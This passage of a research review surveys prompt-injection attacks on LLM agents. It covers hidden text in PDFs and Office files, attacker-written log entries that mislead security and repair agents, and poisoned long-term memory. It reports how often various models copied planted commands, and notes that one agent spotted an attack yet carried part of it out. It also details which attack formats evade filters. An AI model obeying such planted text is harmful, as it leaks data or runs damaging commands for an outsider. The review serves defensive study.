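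PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made filter for prompt injection, found only 25.2 per cent of the injected files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that a filter working on extracted text lacks information about where the text was and whether anyone could see it. This may partly explain the result, but their comparison does not isolate it, because the hybrid detector had been trained on files from the same generator and PromptGuard had not. The two detectors trained on structure alone also did poorly, so structural information was not enough on its own.

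### The shortcut audit and unfamiliar attacks

The text-only model could have achieved its perfect score without learning anything useful about attacks. The generator had put fixed marker words around each planted instruction so that the researchers could check that the file was correct. The words the model relied on most included these markers, which a real attacker would not use, and other phrases peculiar to the generator.

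The researchers removed the known markers from the text given to the hybrid detector, and it passed the same audit. They also retrained it with shuffled labels, and its F1 fell to 0.5. This drop rules out some faults in the evaluation, but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the connection between a shortcut and the label. The matched controls are a better safeguard, though all the attacks came from one generator.

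A harder test is to leave one family of attacks out of the training data and see whether the detector recognises it later. The hybrid detector handled several families well. With hidden acrostics, which spread a message across the text, it ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. With microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1 against the full set of harmless files. An attacker can choose an unfamiliar family, so the headline F1 of 0.960 is a poor guide to performance against someone trying to evade the detector.

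### Real archives and visible instructions

CrackedPDFs consists of one-page PDFs made from 14 templates, whereas a firm's archive contains long reports, damaged files, scans and documents from decades of different software. Many scans carry an invisible layer of recognised text that makes them searchable. CrackedPDFs includes no scanned or naturally sourced documents, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their results extend to either. Tests on one-page files also cannot show how often an instruction planted in a long report would reach the model.

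Differences between displayed and extracted content are common in harmless Office files. Li examined 2,229 real files, mainly from government sources, and found hidden text in 7 per cent of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71 per cent of the presentations. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) reports that 17.5 per cent of 4,263 ordinary Office files had at least one structure that could cause such a difference. Some of those structures were rare enough to justify a closer look, but a filter that blocked all of them would disrupt much normal work.

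Li proposes giving the model only what a person would see. A program called Prism reconstructs the displayed content of an Office file and discards the rest, without detecting whether hidden text is malicious. This would also withhold speaker notes from a user who wanted them summarised.

None of these methods deals with a visible planted instruction. Prism would pass it to the model as part of the page. PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design, because a paper about prompt injection may quote many of them innocently. Murray counted it as correct when the tool flagged none of six documents with visible prompts. The hybrid detector's makers trained it only on instructions that they had hidden.

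Hiding an instruction helps an attacker only if a person would otherwise read it, and a person may never read the document. The clerk's agent runs before anyone opens the invoice, so even an instruction in ordinary black type could take effect before anyone sees it.

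## Laboratory tests with log files

An attacker can often put text into a log just by sending a request that fails. This takes less effort than putting an instruction into an invoice, which requires making a file and sending it to someone who will process it. Researchers have tested what happens when a language model reads the log entry to label alerts, write summaries or repair faults.

### Why outsiders can write to a log

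The mail server in the invoice example copied the supplier's words into its log during normal operation. An attacker can deliberately get text into a log by causing errors. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, point out that well-designed applications record errors with the input that led to them, so that engineers can find the cause. The researchers' program sent 120 requests to a demonstration social network, and its text appeared in 29 log entries.

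Cloud storage logs can also contain text chosen by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that whoever stores or requests an object chooses its name, and that the software making a request supplies its own identifying text. A provider should record both exactly, but this passes the outsider's words to every program that reads the log.

Text that an attacker leaves in a log is also evidence. Investigators need to see what the intruder typed, so deleting it to remove a planted instruction would also delete part of the record of the attack. Hidden text in an invoice is at least unusual, whereas a security log is supposed to contain text from attackers. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) add in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request can carry both the attack and the instruction meant to conceal it.

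The planted text still has to reach the model. Large firms collect logs in a central store, which may shorten or re-encode some fields. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports tests of which attacker-written fields survive this process in a real company's system and influence the agents that read them. Many laboratory tests omit this step and give the model a log that already contains the planted text.

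### Labels, summaries and recommended responses

Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini as a security analyst. They generated 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to inject database commands. They planted text in each of those 120 entries, in a field that an outsider could have written. The model then labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It had no tools, so a prompt injection could succeed only by distorting what the model wrote.

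The tests used four kinds of planted text: a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the log's structure that included a forged verdict, and a command disguised as encoded data. Combined with three tasks and four levels of defence, these gave 48 conditions. At the lowest level, the model received the log fields as plain text and only a brief description of its role. The strongest defence marked the fields as untrusted data and limited the model's answer to a few fixed options.

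The table shows how often each kind of text succeeded, first without defences and then under the strongest one.

| Planted text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated log structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Imitated encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

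The average success rate fell from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent, but both averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about half to just under a quarter. These figures are a better guide to what a competent attacker could expect.

Adding a defence did not always help. When the researchers only marked the fields as untrusted, false claims of authority got 15 per cent of malicious entries labelled benign. When they also restricted the answers the model could give, the figure was 33 per cent, a difference larger than the margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice of answers makes the model more likely to label some doubtful entries "benign". The restriction also comes too late to stop the model from reading the false claim.

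Blunt commands never got the real model to label malicious entries benign. Pandey and Bhujang also tested a simple simulator built from published findings, which predicted that such commands would work on 92 per cent of those entries.

### Why summarising was the weakest task

Planted text succeeded more often on average against summaries than against labels or recommendations at every level of defence. Without defences, the average success rate was 38 per cent for summaries and 21 per cent for each of the other tasks.

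A model that labels a log entry makes one decision, and the signs of the attack are in the entry. To summarise the entry, the model must also choose which details matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Pandey and Bhujang argue that this gives planted text more ways to change the result. The model can treat a forged verdict as the conclusion that the summary is supposed to report. In one example, GPT-4o mini described an entry containing an obvious database attack as routine traffic.

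Most of the distorted summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, usually without calling the entry benign. A program that checked summaries only for a benign label would have missed nearly all of these.

The scoring was broader for summaries, because a softened description counted as a success, whereas a label had to change all the way to "benign". This probably explains little of the difference, because partial downgrades occurred in fewer than 8 per cent of cases in every labelling condition. The model also does not seem to have missed the attacks on its own, because the text that imitated encoding, which served as an accidental control, produced no distorted summaries.

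False claims of authority, however, worked better against labelling than against summarising. The results come from one small model released in 2024 and from artificial entries, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence about a current product. But other summarisers are likely to share the weakness, because any summariser has to leave things out. Technical staff who read a summary of the night's errors would have no reason to open an entry that the summary omitted.

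### Agents that can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults. Shah wrote 32 log records containing planted commands and 10 harmless records, placed them among realistic text and stored them on Amazon's cloud service. The agents could read the records and request commands, which the test software logged but never ran. Shah tested eight models on each malicious record five times under each set of instructions, giving 160 trials per model per set.

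In the main condition, the developer's instructions allowed the agent to run commands to investigate and fix problems. In a second condition, the instructions were to report findings without executing any fixes. Shah counted how often the first dangerous command an agent requested copied the planted one verbatim, and how often an agent requested any dangerous command.

| Model | Planted command, verbatim | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Planted command, told not to execute fixes |
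|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agents not to execute fixes nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the models, but Llama still requested the planted command in 30 per cent of trials. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent with no tool for changing anything could not have run the command at all. Both measures require the firm to give up automatic repair.

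The harmless logs provide a baseline for the other figures. Llama requested dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with these logs, which contained no planted text, partly because it tends to treat operational text as instructions. Shah remarks that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker.

Claude Opus 4.6 requested dangerous commands at about the same rate on malicious logs as on harmless ones, so there is no sign that planted text made such requests more common overall. On malicious logs, however, it sometimes requested the attacker's command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but this score of 0 per cent does not mean that the planted text had no effect. It requested dangerous commands of its own in 19.4 per cent of trials with malicious logs and in none with harmless logs.

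These percentages are less precise than they would be from 160 independent trials, because the trials used only 32 records, all written by one person, and repeated attempts at the same record tend to give similar results. Shah's confidence intervals treat the attempts as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The test software also relied on text patterns to identify dangerous commands, and Shah had not validated those patterns.

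### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported an injection in 115 of its 160 trials and requested dangerous commands in 31. Claude Opus 4.6 reported an injection in 128 trials and requested dangerous commands in 25. Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

The totals alone do not prove this, since all 31 of Sonnet's dangerous commands could have come from the 45 trials in which it reported nothing. A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger evidence. Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address the command would have sent data to, and then requested the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system.

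In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a copy of a suspect's disk to examine. The disk contained a note instructing the agent to contact a web address before reporting its findings, which could have warned the suspect that investigators had the device. In its written reasoning, the agent considered that the note might be an attack, but it contacted the address anyway. This shows that a model can recognise a possible attack and still follow the instruction, though a single run on a small model, Gemma 4 12B, cannot establish how often this happens.

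Breitinger and colleagues also found that many attacks failed because the agent never opened the planted note. Larger models complied less often. The researchers suspect that the most vulnerable models are those capable enough to find the note but not capable enough to recognise it as a deception.

### Filters and log formatting

Shah tested commercial and open-source filters on the 32 malicious records. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, which contained an obvious command to override the system. Google Cloud's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's tools, so it could not catch any of the records.

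The filters did detect the same planted text once Shah removed the log formatting around it. He argues that timestamps, service names and error messages make an instruction look like normal operational content. Many real logs also contain legitimate advice on fixing errors, so a filter has few ways to spot a planted instruction other than checking whether the advice makes sense.

Pasquini and colleagues obtained similar results with different attacks. Neither Prompt Shield nor Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged any of the text they planted, and a research filter called DataSentinel caught 15 per cent of it. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text. A log that raised no alarm could therefore be clean or contain an attack that the filter could not recognise.

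*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) described a larger test using LogInject, a new collection of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. They succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average across three commercial models. Attacks that spread an instruction over several entries, so that a filter checking entries one by one could miss it, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time.

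Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, firmer instructions to the model and checks on its output. Together these cut successful attacks by 90.4 per cent and left a success rate of 8.4 per cent. The remaining successes still matter because, as with e-mail, an outsider can retry with almost no effort.

### False diagnoses in automated IT operations

Some firms use agents to investigate faults in their computer systems and propose or carry out repairs, a practice known as AIOps. Pasquini and colleagues attacked such agents by causing errors whose log entries contained a plausible but wrong explanation of the fault, followed by a harmful repair. An agent that accepted the explanation would appear to be doing its job when it recommended the repair.

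The tests covered two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, across three demonstration applications. The planted repairs would have installed software from the attacker's source, restored a version with known security flaws or weakened a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in about 90 per cent of the 180 trials, with rates of 96 per cent for GPT-4o and 84 per cent for GPT-4.1.

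A second model judged whether each agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They also tried ten conventional injection phrases on the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and all ten failed. In more than half of those trials the agent recognised that someone was attacking the application.

The success rate of attacks also depended on how each application kept its records. Attacks succeeded least often, in 82 per cent of trials, on a hotel booking system where outsiders could influence only the recorded web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes, and the garbled text was less persuasive. On an online shop, an agent was less likely to come across the planted records because there were so many others.

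The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case, the attacker had blamed the web server in general terms, and the agent looked up the server's exact version and added it to the report. Meta's Rule of Two suggests human approval as a safeguard, but a person asked to approve the repair would have seen a report with accurate internal details that no outsider was supposed to know.

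Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent starts work, their software identifies which log fields outsiders can influence. It later replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as a numbered user in place of a user name. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with this defence. On ordinary faults with no attack, the agent completed 17 of 36 benchmark runs with the defence and 18 without it.

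Having software remove visitors' text from the logs works because an engineer looking for a faulty setting rarely needs to know exactly what a visitor typed, and a firm can usually work out its own log formats in advance. Any field the firm misses remains exposed. A security team has a harder choice because it may need to read the text that the software removes.

### How the user's request changes the result

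*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which Nakajima presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, describes tests on agents that investigate compromised computers. Earlier reports had described a malware sample containing text aimed at AI analysers, and a successful attempt to manipulate the AI summaries that security staff read. Nakajima wanted to know how much damage such text could do when the agent also controlled a powerful forensic tool.

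In the measured test, an agent examined a Windows computer's list of scheduled programs, to which someone who has broken into the computer can add an entry. The planted entry imitated the data format of the tool's results and falsely claimed an administrator's authority, the two kinds of text that worked best in Pandey and Bhujang's study. The attack counted as successful if the agent concealed the malicious activity.

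Nakajima tested four versions of the user's request on four models, running each combination 50 times. When the request was detailed and asked for an answer in a fixed data format, the attack succeeded in 12 per cent of trials on gpt-oss-120B and 0 per cent on the other three models. When the request was for a brief review, the success rate ranged from 34 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100 per cent on Qwen3-235B.

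Nakajima credits the detailed request's fixed format and clear objective, which make it harder for the planted text to redirect the answer. That request also set out steps to follow and listed signs of suspicious activity, which may have helped too. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, false claims of authority still changed a third of the labels when answers were restricted. Informality alone does not explain the failures either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 0 per cent on the most casual of the four requests.

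In separate demonstrations, Nakajima used planted text to gain higher privileges, reach other computers and send out data, but did not measure how often this worked. Restricting the agent's permissions would block those actions but would not prevent a false report that the computer was clean.

### Newer models and attackers who retry

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models reviewed security alerts in a simulated large company and could close those they judged harmless.

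Fixed injection phrases caused Flash-Lite to close the alert for only one real attack, and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then used another model as the attacker. It wrote plausible innocent explanations into fields that an intruder could control, received feedback on whether the alert had been closed, and tried again. Flash-Lite closed the alerts for 22 per cent of the targeted attacks after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent after one attempt, and the figure did not rise within four. This would be harder for an intruder who can't see whether the alert was closed.

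These percentages exclude attacks that the models dismissed even without planted text. Flash-Lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks this way, and Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28. Ordinary misjudgement was as serious a problem as manipulation, at least for Flash-Lite.

Telling a model to treat every field as data does not help much here, because the model can believe a false innocent explanation without treating it as an instruction. Canale had more success by limiting what the model could decide. In the complete system, a fixed rule sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, and the model could close others only when it was highly confident. The retrying attacker then failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

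### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Each study counts a different event as a success.

| Study | What counts as a success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | A malicious entry gets a benign label, a distorted summary or advice not to act | 0–96%, by attack, task and defence |
| Shah | The agent requests the planted command verbatim | 0–86.2%, by model, when allowed to make fixes |
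| Pasquini and colleagues | The agent recommends or makes the attacker's repair | 90% on average |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Any of four aims, from concealment to taking over the output | 83.4% on average |
| Nakajima | The agent conceals malicious activity | 0–100%, by model and request |

How a study defines success can change the result even when the model stays the same. GPT-4o agents adopted the planted repair in 96 per cent of Pasquini and colleagues' trials, where any equivalent repair counted, but copied the planted command in only 52.5 per cent of Shah's, where the copy had to be exact. The attacks also differed, because Pasquini and colleagues tailored theirs to each application.

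The studies also start at different points in the attack. Shah planted the text where the agent would read it. Pasquini and colleagues had to get their text into the log from outside, and they counted an attempt as a failure if the text never reached the agent. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a success rate of only 16.1 per cent over 2,250 runs on five open models. Its log summariser first searched for relevant entries and gave the model only those it found, so an attack could also fail at the search step.

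Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the researchers kept most conditions the same. These comparisons can show that one request was safer than another, or that a defence reduced a particular attack. None of the rates measures how likely an agent is to go wrong on an ordinary night's log, because the researchers chose how many entries contained planted text. Pandey and Bhujang put it in 60 per cent of their entries, and Karanjai and colleagues in 20 per cent.

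## Laboratory tests with summaries and stored memory

Most of the tests described so far ended with the agent's first answer or action. Researchers study the delayed effects of stored notes by planting text in one session and watching what the agent does in later ones.

### How an agent's memory works

A memory system writes notes, stores them, retrieves them and puts them into a new context. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing these notes. In ChatGPT, the model saves a note by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In Mem0, an open-source memory program, a separate process reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping.

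When a new task starts, some systems load every stored note. Others have a second model choose the relevant notes, or search for notes that resemble the request. The search usually uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

The chosen notes then enter the context, sometimes next to the user's request and sometimes among the system instructions. If a note carries a supplier's words into the system instructions, those words move from the least trusted level in Chu's order to the most trusted.

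A planted instruction can do harm later only if the agent saves it, retrieves it and acts on it. If an agent saves 90 per cent of planted instructions, retrieves half of those and acts on half of the ones it retrieves, the attack succeeds in 22.5 per cent of cases. Many studies report these steps separately, so a figure near 100 per cent may be only the rate at which the agent saves the instructions.

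### Demonstrations on ChatGPT and Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon got ChatGPT to store false memories by having it read a Google document, as he described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. He also showed, in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, that a stored memory could make the macOS app leak everything the user typed, including in later chats. OpenAI closed the route used to send out the data. Futurism quoted Rehberger's warning that an untrusted document could still be used to add memories.

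In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The researchers built a travel chatbot that could book trips, read web pages and remember each user. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to a year and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions.

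In the scenario, an attacker persuaded a user to give the chatbot the address of a web page containing hidden instructions. The instructions targeted the model that would write the summary, so the chatbot's reply looked normal. The summary recorded the attacker's instructions along with the user's real goals. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the chatbot made the booking and also used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server.

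Unit 42 used Amazon's default templates, one of which includes an instruction to the summarising model never to forget any detail, and left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by enabling the platform's protections, and that Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy is effective. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock itself had no vulnerability. It reported no success rate and no run with the protections on, so the demonstration does not test Amazon's claim. The injected instructions were on a web page. Unit 42 named documents as an equivalent route but did not try one.

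### How often agents save planted text

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) planted a rule in each of 360 files, divided equally between plain text, PDFs and images, and asked an agent an ordinary question about each file. One rule told the agent to add an outside account to any calendar event it created. The agents were Claude Code and OpenClaw, which both run on the user's computer. They used DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't show how Claude models would respond.

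Claude Code saved the rule from 91.4 per cent of the text files, 61.9 per cent of the PDFs and 47.5 per cent of the images. The figures for OpenClaw were 99.4, 67.2 and 54.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because plain text goes straight into the context, whereas a PDF or image usually needs a tool call, whose result the model is more likely to treat as untrusted. The agents still answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, so the user would often have noticed nothing wrong.

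In tests of later sessions, the saved rule led Claude Code to leak private data in 81.7 per cent of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5 per cent. The first figure is higher than the share of trials in which Claude Code saved the rule, so it presumably covers only sessions that began with the rule in memory. Testing only the first session could miss the danger. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Max, it leaked data in 6.4 per cent of first sessions and 70 per cent of later ones.

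Pulipaka and colleagues tested stronger models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. Some false memories concerned the user's preferences or how the assistant should talk, and others what an agent should do with its tools. A simple attack from earlier research got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save the memory less than 5 per cent of the time. An automated search then produced much more effective attack text. The table shows the results when the model itself decided what to save. The last column covers only later tasks that were related to the false memory and had that memory in the context.

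| Model | Saved: preferences and behaviour | Saved: agent actions | Acted on: agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about agent actions, and often explicitly refused to. But once such a memory was stored, the model acted on it in 60 per cent of related tasks. By then the suspicious document was gone, and the model saw only a note that looked like one of the user's own.

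The surrounding software also made a large difference, so a firm can't judge its risk just from which model it uses. With a separate memory program, GPT-5.5's rate for agent actions fell from 91.5 to 46.5 per cent. The model also saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results confirm that the problem exists outside the laboratory but don't show how common it is.

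Agents save planted text most readily when it resembles what their developer asked them to remember. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the memory tool's description included an instruction to save organisational rules and compliance requirements, and the planted text looked like one of these. The agents saved it in all 2,520 attack runs. They also recalled it in every run where the recall tool was available, and differed only in whether they then carried it out. A firm that tells its agent to remember suppliers' payment terms creates a similar risk that the agent will save planted text resembling those terms.

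*Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems and four models, found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction and still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Agents sometimes edited their own memory files in response to an attack. Some edits removed the malicious instruction or added security rules, but others moved the instruction to a more trusted place.

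### How rewriting hides the source

A note can also mislead because of what the summarising model leaves out. Suppose the invoice contains an instruction for customers to use a new account for future payments, and the model writes in its note that the clerk pays this supplier through the new account. The note contains nothing suspicious, but the supplier's request now looks like the clerk's habit. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this "memory provenance laundering", because the rewriting removes the record of where the text came from, which should have limited the actions it could cause.

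The test had two tasks. In the first, an agent read outside content and a model condensed it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieved that memory and could take a high-risk action, such as a purchase, that the user had not requested. The attack succeeded if the agent took the action. Six small open models wrote the memories: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They had instructions to write helpful memories but none to keep track of sources.

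When Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the six models, wrote the memories, the attack succeeded in 93.3 per cent of 30 synthetic cases and 49.0 per cent of 96 cases adapted from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks in areas such as banking and travel. Laundering was much more consistent. Across the six models, 95.8 to 100 per cent of the memories in the AgentDojo cases, and 86.7 to 100 per cent in the synthetic cases, presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation.

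The other five models' memories led to the unauthorised action in only 5.2 to 12.5 per cent of the AgentDojo cases. Xu and colleagues argue that a laundered memory is unsafe even if the agent does not act on it at once. That is reasonable, since another agent might act on it. The action rates are hard to interpret, because with Qwen2.5-14B's memories and no defence, the agent completed only one of the 24 legitimate tasks in this set.

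When the researchers stored the outside content word for word, the attack succeeded every time. Summarising therefore stopped some attacks, but it made the remaining ones harder to detect. A filter that searched the stored memories for typical injection phrases left both attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B unchanged, because summarising had removed those phrases. A broader filter that also looked for web addresses, payment terms and similar content cut attack success on the synthetic cases to 20 per cent, but it blocked half of the legitimate actions. It stopped no attacks in a second set with more indirect wording.

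A filter that reads only the memory cannot determine where a statement came from if the source is missing. The same sentence, "the clerk pays this supplier through the new account", is harmless if it came from the clerk but dangerous if it came from a forged invoice. Xu and colleagues' defence, a "memory firewall", keeps the source in a separate record.

### Laundering by stronger models

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven newer models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. They used 350 pairs of conversation histories. The user stated a claim in one history of each pair, while in the other the claim came only from a source such as a tool result, a third party or the assistant's own suggestion. They counted how often the models' memories recorded claims the user hadn't stated with more authority than the source justified.

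This happened in 17.8 per cent of cases on average, from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 30.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. In the exception, GPT-5.5 had saved none of the claims.

These rates are far below those Xu and colleagues reported, largely because the models kept the claim in only 26.0 per cent of cases. In about two-thirds of those cases, they gave it too much authority. Even GPT-5.5 did so in nearly half of the cases where it kept the claim. When the researchers told the models to keep the claim but said nothing about its source, the overall rate rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. Telling them to preserve the source as well brought it down to 9.9 per cent. The average of 17.8 per cent probably understates the risk from an attacker's text, which will be written to make the agent keep the claim.

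Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories without sources and asked them to carry out a related task. The agents took the action in 50.3 per cent of the cases where the source did not justify it and 49.4 per cent of the cases where it did. They could hardly have done better, because the two cases looked the same to them. Their error rates, 50.3 per cent for acting wrongly and 50.6 per cent for wrongly failing to act, add up to 100.9 per cent, close to the 100 per cent that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem predicts.

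In a run with Gemini 3.1 Pro from the original conversation to the final action, the agent took an unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent). All 59 were among the 139 cases in which the model had kept the claim.

Rewriting can remove a statement's uncertainty as well as its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory products turned hedged remarks into confident statements, and that agents relied on the confidence and ignored the source. For example, an e-mail saying that a supplier may be changing banks could be stored as a note that it has changed them. In the study, marking the uncertain notes did not prevent the resulting harmful decisions.

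### Whether the agent finds the text again

A planted text in a large store does nothing until a search returns it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether searches return such texts in 11 public document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They planted one text for each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, and none appeared among the top five results.

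When the researchers added a few words tuned to the expected question, the text appeared nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80 per cent of the time in the hardest ones. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. However, the attacker has to anticipate the question and have a good idea of which embedding model the system uses. Text tuned on one small Qwen model appeared only 10 per cent of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. The study tested only embedding searches, not systems that add a keyword search or re-rank the results.

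The failure of the untuned text offers limited reassurance because the text was a general command to give a fixed answer, unrelated to the questions. A false note about a supplier's account closely matches what the agent looks for when it has to pay that supplier. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a model that selected memories chose the false one for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests, but only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones.

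Chang and colleagues also planted a single tuned e-mail in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and asked agents ordinary questions about the mail. With a team of agents running on GPT-4o, the e-mail led to the theft of login keys in up to 80 per cent of trials, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent for a single GPT-4o agent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent responsible for running code received the request from another agent and never saw the e-mail behind it. If so, the request was passed on without its source, much as a note is between sessions. The gap was much smaller on GPT-4o-mini, where the attack succeeded in 36 to 42 per cent of trials with the team and 22 to 26 per cent with the single agent.

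### Later sessions and long histories

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traces planted text through all of these steps. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems through series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. One tool result in the first session contained the planted text, and everything after it was ordinary work. The table gives the results for planted text that the researchers had not tuned, in 93 series, each within one area.

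| Memory system | Text saved | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Acted on at least once, share of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems saved the text almost every time, so the differences between them arose later. In one series with Graphiti, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the search returned a list of extracted facts that left it out. Even when a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it in about a quarter of tasks or fewer. Pulipaka and colleagues' higher figures come from tasks chosen to match the false memory. After Yang and colleagues tuned the text to each memory system, the share of series affected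 at least once rose to between 30.1 and 71.0 per cent.

Most memory tests start with an empty or nearly empty store, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues also filled the store with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, in series that mixed all four areas. The systems saved the planted text about as often as without this history, but they retrieved it less often because the store held more memories to choose from. The agent acted on the text in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta. A low rate per task can still add up over a long series. With Memora, the agent acted on the text at least once in 45.2 per cent of the series.

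Planted text can also multiply, because when an agent acts on a stored instruction, the memory system may record the action as a new note. In the tests with untuned text, about 40 per cent of A-MEM's retrievals of planted text included one of these later notes. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes can make an instruction look like an established practice. An administrator who deletes the original note may leave the later ones in the store.

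## Case reports from deployed products

In most of the laboratory tests, researchers chose the model, its instructions and its tools. In a case report, someone attacks a product that customers already use, normally with test accounts and invented data, and usually tells the vendor before publishing. One success proves that an attacker could make the product do what they wanted despite the defences running that day.

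Readers can't tell from one successful demonstration how often an attack would work, because researchers publish the version that worked and seldom mention how many others failed. Researchers also choose the file, the user's request and the data for the agent to leak. A demonstration isn't evidence that anyone has stolen data this way, and none of the reports below identifies a real victim.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

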